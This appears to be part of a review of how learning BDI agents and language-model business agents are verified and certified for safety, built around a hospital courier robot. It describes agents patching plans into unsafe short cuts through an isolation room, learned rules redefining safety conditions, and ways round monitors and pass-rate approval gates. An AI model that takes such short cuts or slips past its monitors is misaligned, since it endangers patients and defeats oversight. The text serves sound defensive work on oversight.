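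In the test, an agent had to visit five waypoints after one of its moves had started to end in the wrong place. It patched its plan in three of ten runs when each additional route had a 10% chance of being available, and in nine or ten runs when that chance was 50% or more.

These patches raise the same safety problem as copied rules. The planner chooses the patch with the fewest actions. If the door from the corridor to the ward jammed, and the courier's list of possible actions included moving through the isolation room, the planner would find the short cut without the second robot's help. Making `disinfected` a condition of entry would prevent this, but it would also rule out the patch when the courier was disinfected, because the planner starts only from the conditions listed for the failed move. A patch can also have a side effect that blocks a later step of the plan.

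In their 2020 position paper, Stringer and colleagues presented verifying the changed plans as a route to certification. In the later paper, they still only propose it, because AJPF is slow, and suggest running it when the agent is idle. They also consider covering all patches in advance by letting each action in a plan stand for any sequence of actions up to a fixed length. With five possible actions and sequences of up to three, each step could be any of 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sequences, and a four-step plan could take about 577 million forms. A checker would merge many of these, but Stringer and colleagues still expect the search to be unwieldy. Designers would also have to write fallbacks for outcomes that can never happen.

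Stringer (2025), in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, tested a fuller version in simulation. For agents in which every action had failed, the thesis gives a headline figure of 55%, but describes it both as the average increase in agents completing their missions and as the share that completed them. In a hallway with few alternative routes, only 8% of runs succeeded at that failure rate. Stringer did not evaluate verification of the learned programs, and concedes that the aim of preserving safety properties was "not entirely satisfied". Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, who designed the patching mechanism, had already warned in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (2019) that it is hard to rearrange plans and keep them correct. So there is evidence that BDI agents can adapt, but a reviewer shouldn't accept it as evidence that they stay verified.

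### Certifying the whole system

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, is for regulators as well as engineers. It divides an autonomous system into three layers, discusses certification for each, and proposes a process for deriving the properties to verify. A reviewer using this approach can ask for evidence suited to each layer instead of a single verdict on the whole system.

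Tuan and Sanyal do give a single verdict on each agent. Their proposal covers business agents that run on language models, such as one that screens bank customers. It starts from an "operational envelope", which lists the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and degree of independence. Software generates test scenarios from a formal description of the industry and its rules, and a language model judges the results. The system approves an agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios, requires a human's approval for one that passes between 80% and 95%, and blocks any that scores lower.

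The evidence is mixed. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, the tests covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around imaginary users. Tests from simply asking a language model covered 41%, and the difference from 48.3% was not statistically significant. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, their tests caught 40% of them, while the other methods caught between 48% and 57%. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote these tests, and newer models may do better. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% needed for approval, and the gate that would block deployment has been designed but not built. One author founded the company behind the platform. The same person wrote both the description of the rules and the checklist for measuring coverage, as the paper acknowledges.

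A pass rate is also the wrong measure for a strict requirement. Suppose the hospital ran 100 scenarios on the courier, four of which tested whether it entered the isolation room while not disinfected. The courier could fail all four, pass the rest and be approved with a 96% pass rate. Each strict requirement needs its own verdict, and a single failure should be enough to refuse approval.

### Which method suits which property

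The table gives a main method for each kind of requirement. The controlled-drug example is new and assumes that a pharmacist must approve any such drug before the courier loads it.

| Requirement | Method | Evidence required | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition: never carry two items | Proof that no possible action breaks it | The proof and a complete list of actions | A new action or a change to the loading mechanism |
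| Ordering: approval before loading a controlled drug | Monitor that blocks a step out of order | Tests on permitted and forbidden traces; proof that every loading passes the monitor | Lost or forged events; a way round the monitor |
| Eventual success: every request leads to a delivery | Model check of each program version, plus a monitor with a time limit | A passed check with its fairness assumption; a realistic limit | Any change to the rules, unless a theorem covers it; a broken assumption |
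| Limit that depends on context: in the isolation room only while disinfected | Filter before entry, with time to leave | The filter's model; measured error rate of the disinfection record | A faulty sensor; slower exits; a learned rule that redefines `disinfected` |
| Conduct towards unknown agents: stay safe whatever they send | Check that allows any message; filter on incoming rules | A proof that doesn't assume honest senders; a list of accepted rule forms | A new message type; a wider rule language |

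Eventual success is the most fragile of these properties, because even deleting a rule can destroy it. But a late warning usually does the least harm here, so a hospital may reasonably accept a monitor for eventual success even though it would insist on a filter for the isolation room.

The last row covers only the courier's own conduct. Engineers can combine separately checked agents by showing that each one's guarantees satisfy the others' assumptions. A robot from an unknown maker comes with no guarantees, so this method can't establish that the robot will keep out of the courier's way. The hospital would have to control the robot's access to the floor or do without that guarantee.

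### The argument for the courier

Some of the evidence for the courier's safety stays valid however many rules it learns. The designers can prove once that the interpreter carries out rules as defined, that the courier can't hold two items, and that the filter's four-minute limit is enough for the entry and exit times it assumes. They can also prove that the program which reads incoming rules rejects any that would redefine a relation used by the filter or the monitors.

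The filter should be at the isolation room's door and check the disinfection status independently. The courier's intake program is also a filter, because it limits what the rules may contain.

A new check is due whenever the courier adds, deletes or reactivates a rule, or changes the priority between two rules. It is also due after an update to the interpreter, a change of sensor or a change in the staff's disinfection routine. The new rule stays off until the check passes. If the courier only adds a condition to an existing rule, just the delivery check has to run again.

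While the courier runs, monitors cover the assumptions, and the right response depends on which results rely on the broken one:

| Broken assumption | What loses its support | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each disinfection lasts an hour | The door filter | Leave the room if inside; block all entries; use the ordinary route |
| Leaving takes at most three minutes | The door filter | Call staff; block all entries |
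| Only its own rules move the courier | The door filter and the proof about P0 | Stop outside the isolation room and call staff |
| The courier gets a turn within ten seconds | The delivery result and the time limit for leaving | Call staff to take over the item and, if necessary, move the courier |

Going back to P0 therefore helps when a learned rule is at fault, but not when somebody is pushing the robot around. The designers should also repair P0's fault with lost requests before approval.

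Costantini adds that an agent should report to its users when experience leads it to new objectives. The courier could message the ward manager, who may recognise a bad goal that no formula forbids.

Learning should be off in any of these situations:

- A check on the current program has failed or hasn't finished, so the next check would start from an unproved program.
- An alarm has shown an assumption to be false and nobody has corrected the model, so a new check would repeat the mistake.
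- The door filter or its sensor is out of service.
- A failed trial could do harm that no filter prevents, as with a drone in flight.

Several safeguards in a row look stronger than they are if they share a weakness. Suppose the program check, the filter and the monitor would each miss an unsafe entry one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on a disinfection record that is wrong 5% of the time, the combined failure rate is at least 5%, about fifty times higher. An independent sensor at the door may improve safety more than a fourth safeguard that uses the same record.

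### Questions for the reviewer

Questioning the courier is a useful test. In the dry run proposed by Luckcuck and colleagues, an inspector asks why a robot can't go somewhere. This also works for agents that learn plans, as long as the component that generates explanations has access to the current plans. P0 could only answer that it has no plan for entering the isolation room, which is true but could change with the next learned rule. With the filter in place, the answer should be that the courier isn't disinfected or has too little time left, and it should stay the same however much the courier learns.

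| Question | Refuse if the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which exact program did you check, and how will we know if the courier runs a different one? | Nobody can list the rules now running, or the fingerprint leaves out learned ones |
| What does each proof assume, and who or what checks the assumptions? | There is no list, or a dangerous assumption has no monitor or other evidence |
| What does the courier do straight after an alarm? | It writes to a log and carries on, or its fallback needs the assumption that has just failed |
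| Can a new rule run before its check is complete? | Yes, and no filter prevents the harm it could do |
| Can a learned rule change what `disinfected` means? | Yes, or "no robot would send such a rule" |
| How often is the disinfection record wrong? | Nobody has measured it |
| What counts against a learned rule when the courier decides whether to keep it? | Only late or failed deliveries |
| Did you offer the courier the short cut on purpose, and what stopped it? | Nobody tried, or the courier took it while not disinfected |
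| Which harms does the evidence leave out? | "None" |
| Can staff switch off learning and withdraw a rule at once? | No, or only the manufacturer can |

The hospital can refuse only the learning. If the designers can show that a repaired P0 is safe, but not that the rules it might acquire are, the hospital can approve the repaired program with learning disabled and reconsider learning when the missing evidence exists. It can also let staff propose individual rules, such as a version of the short cut with the door filter, and approve each one as an ordinary software update.
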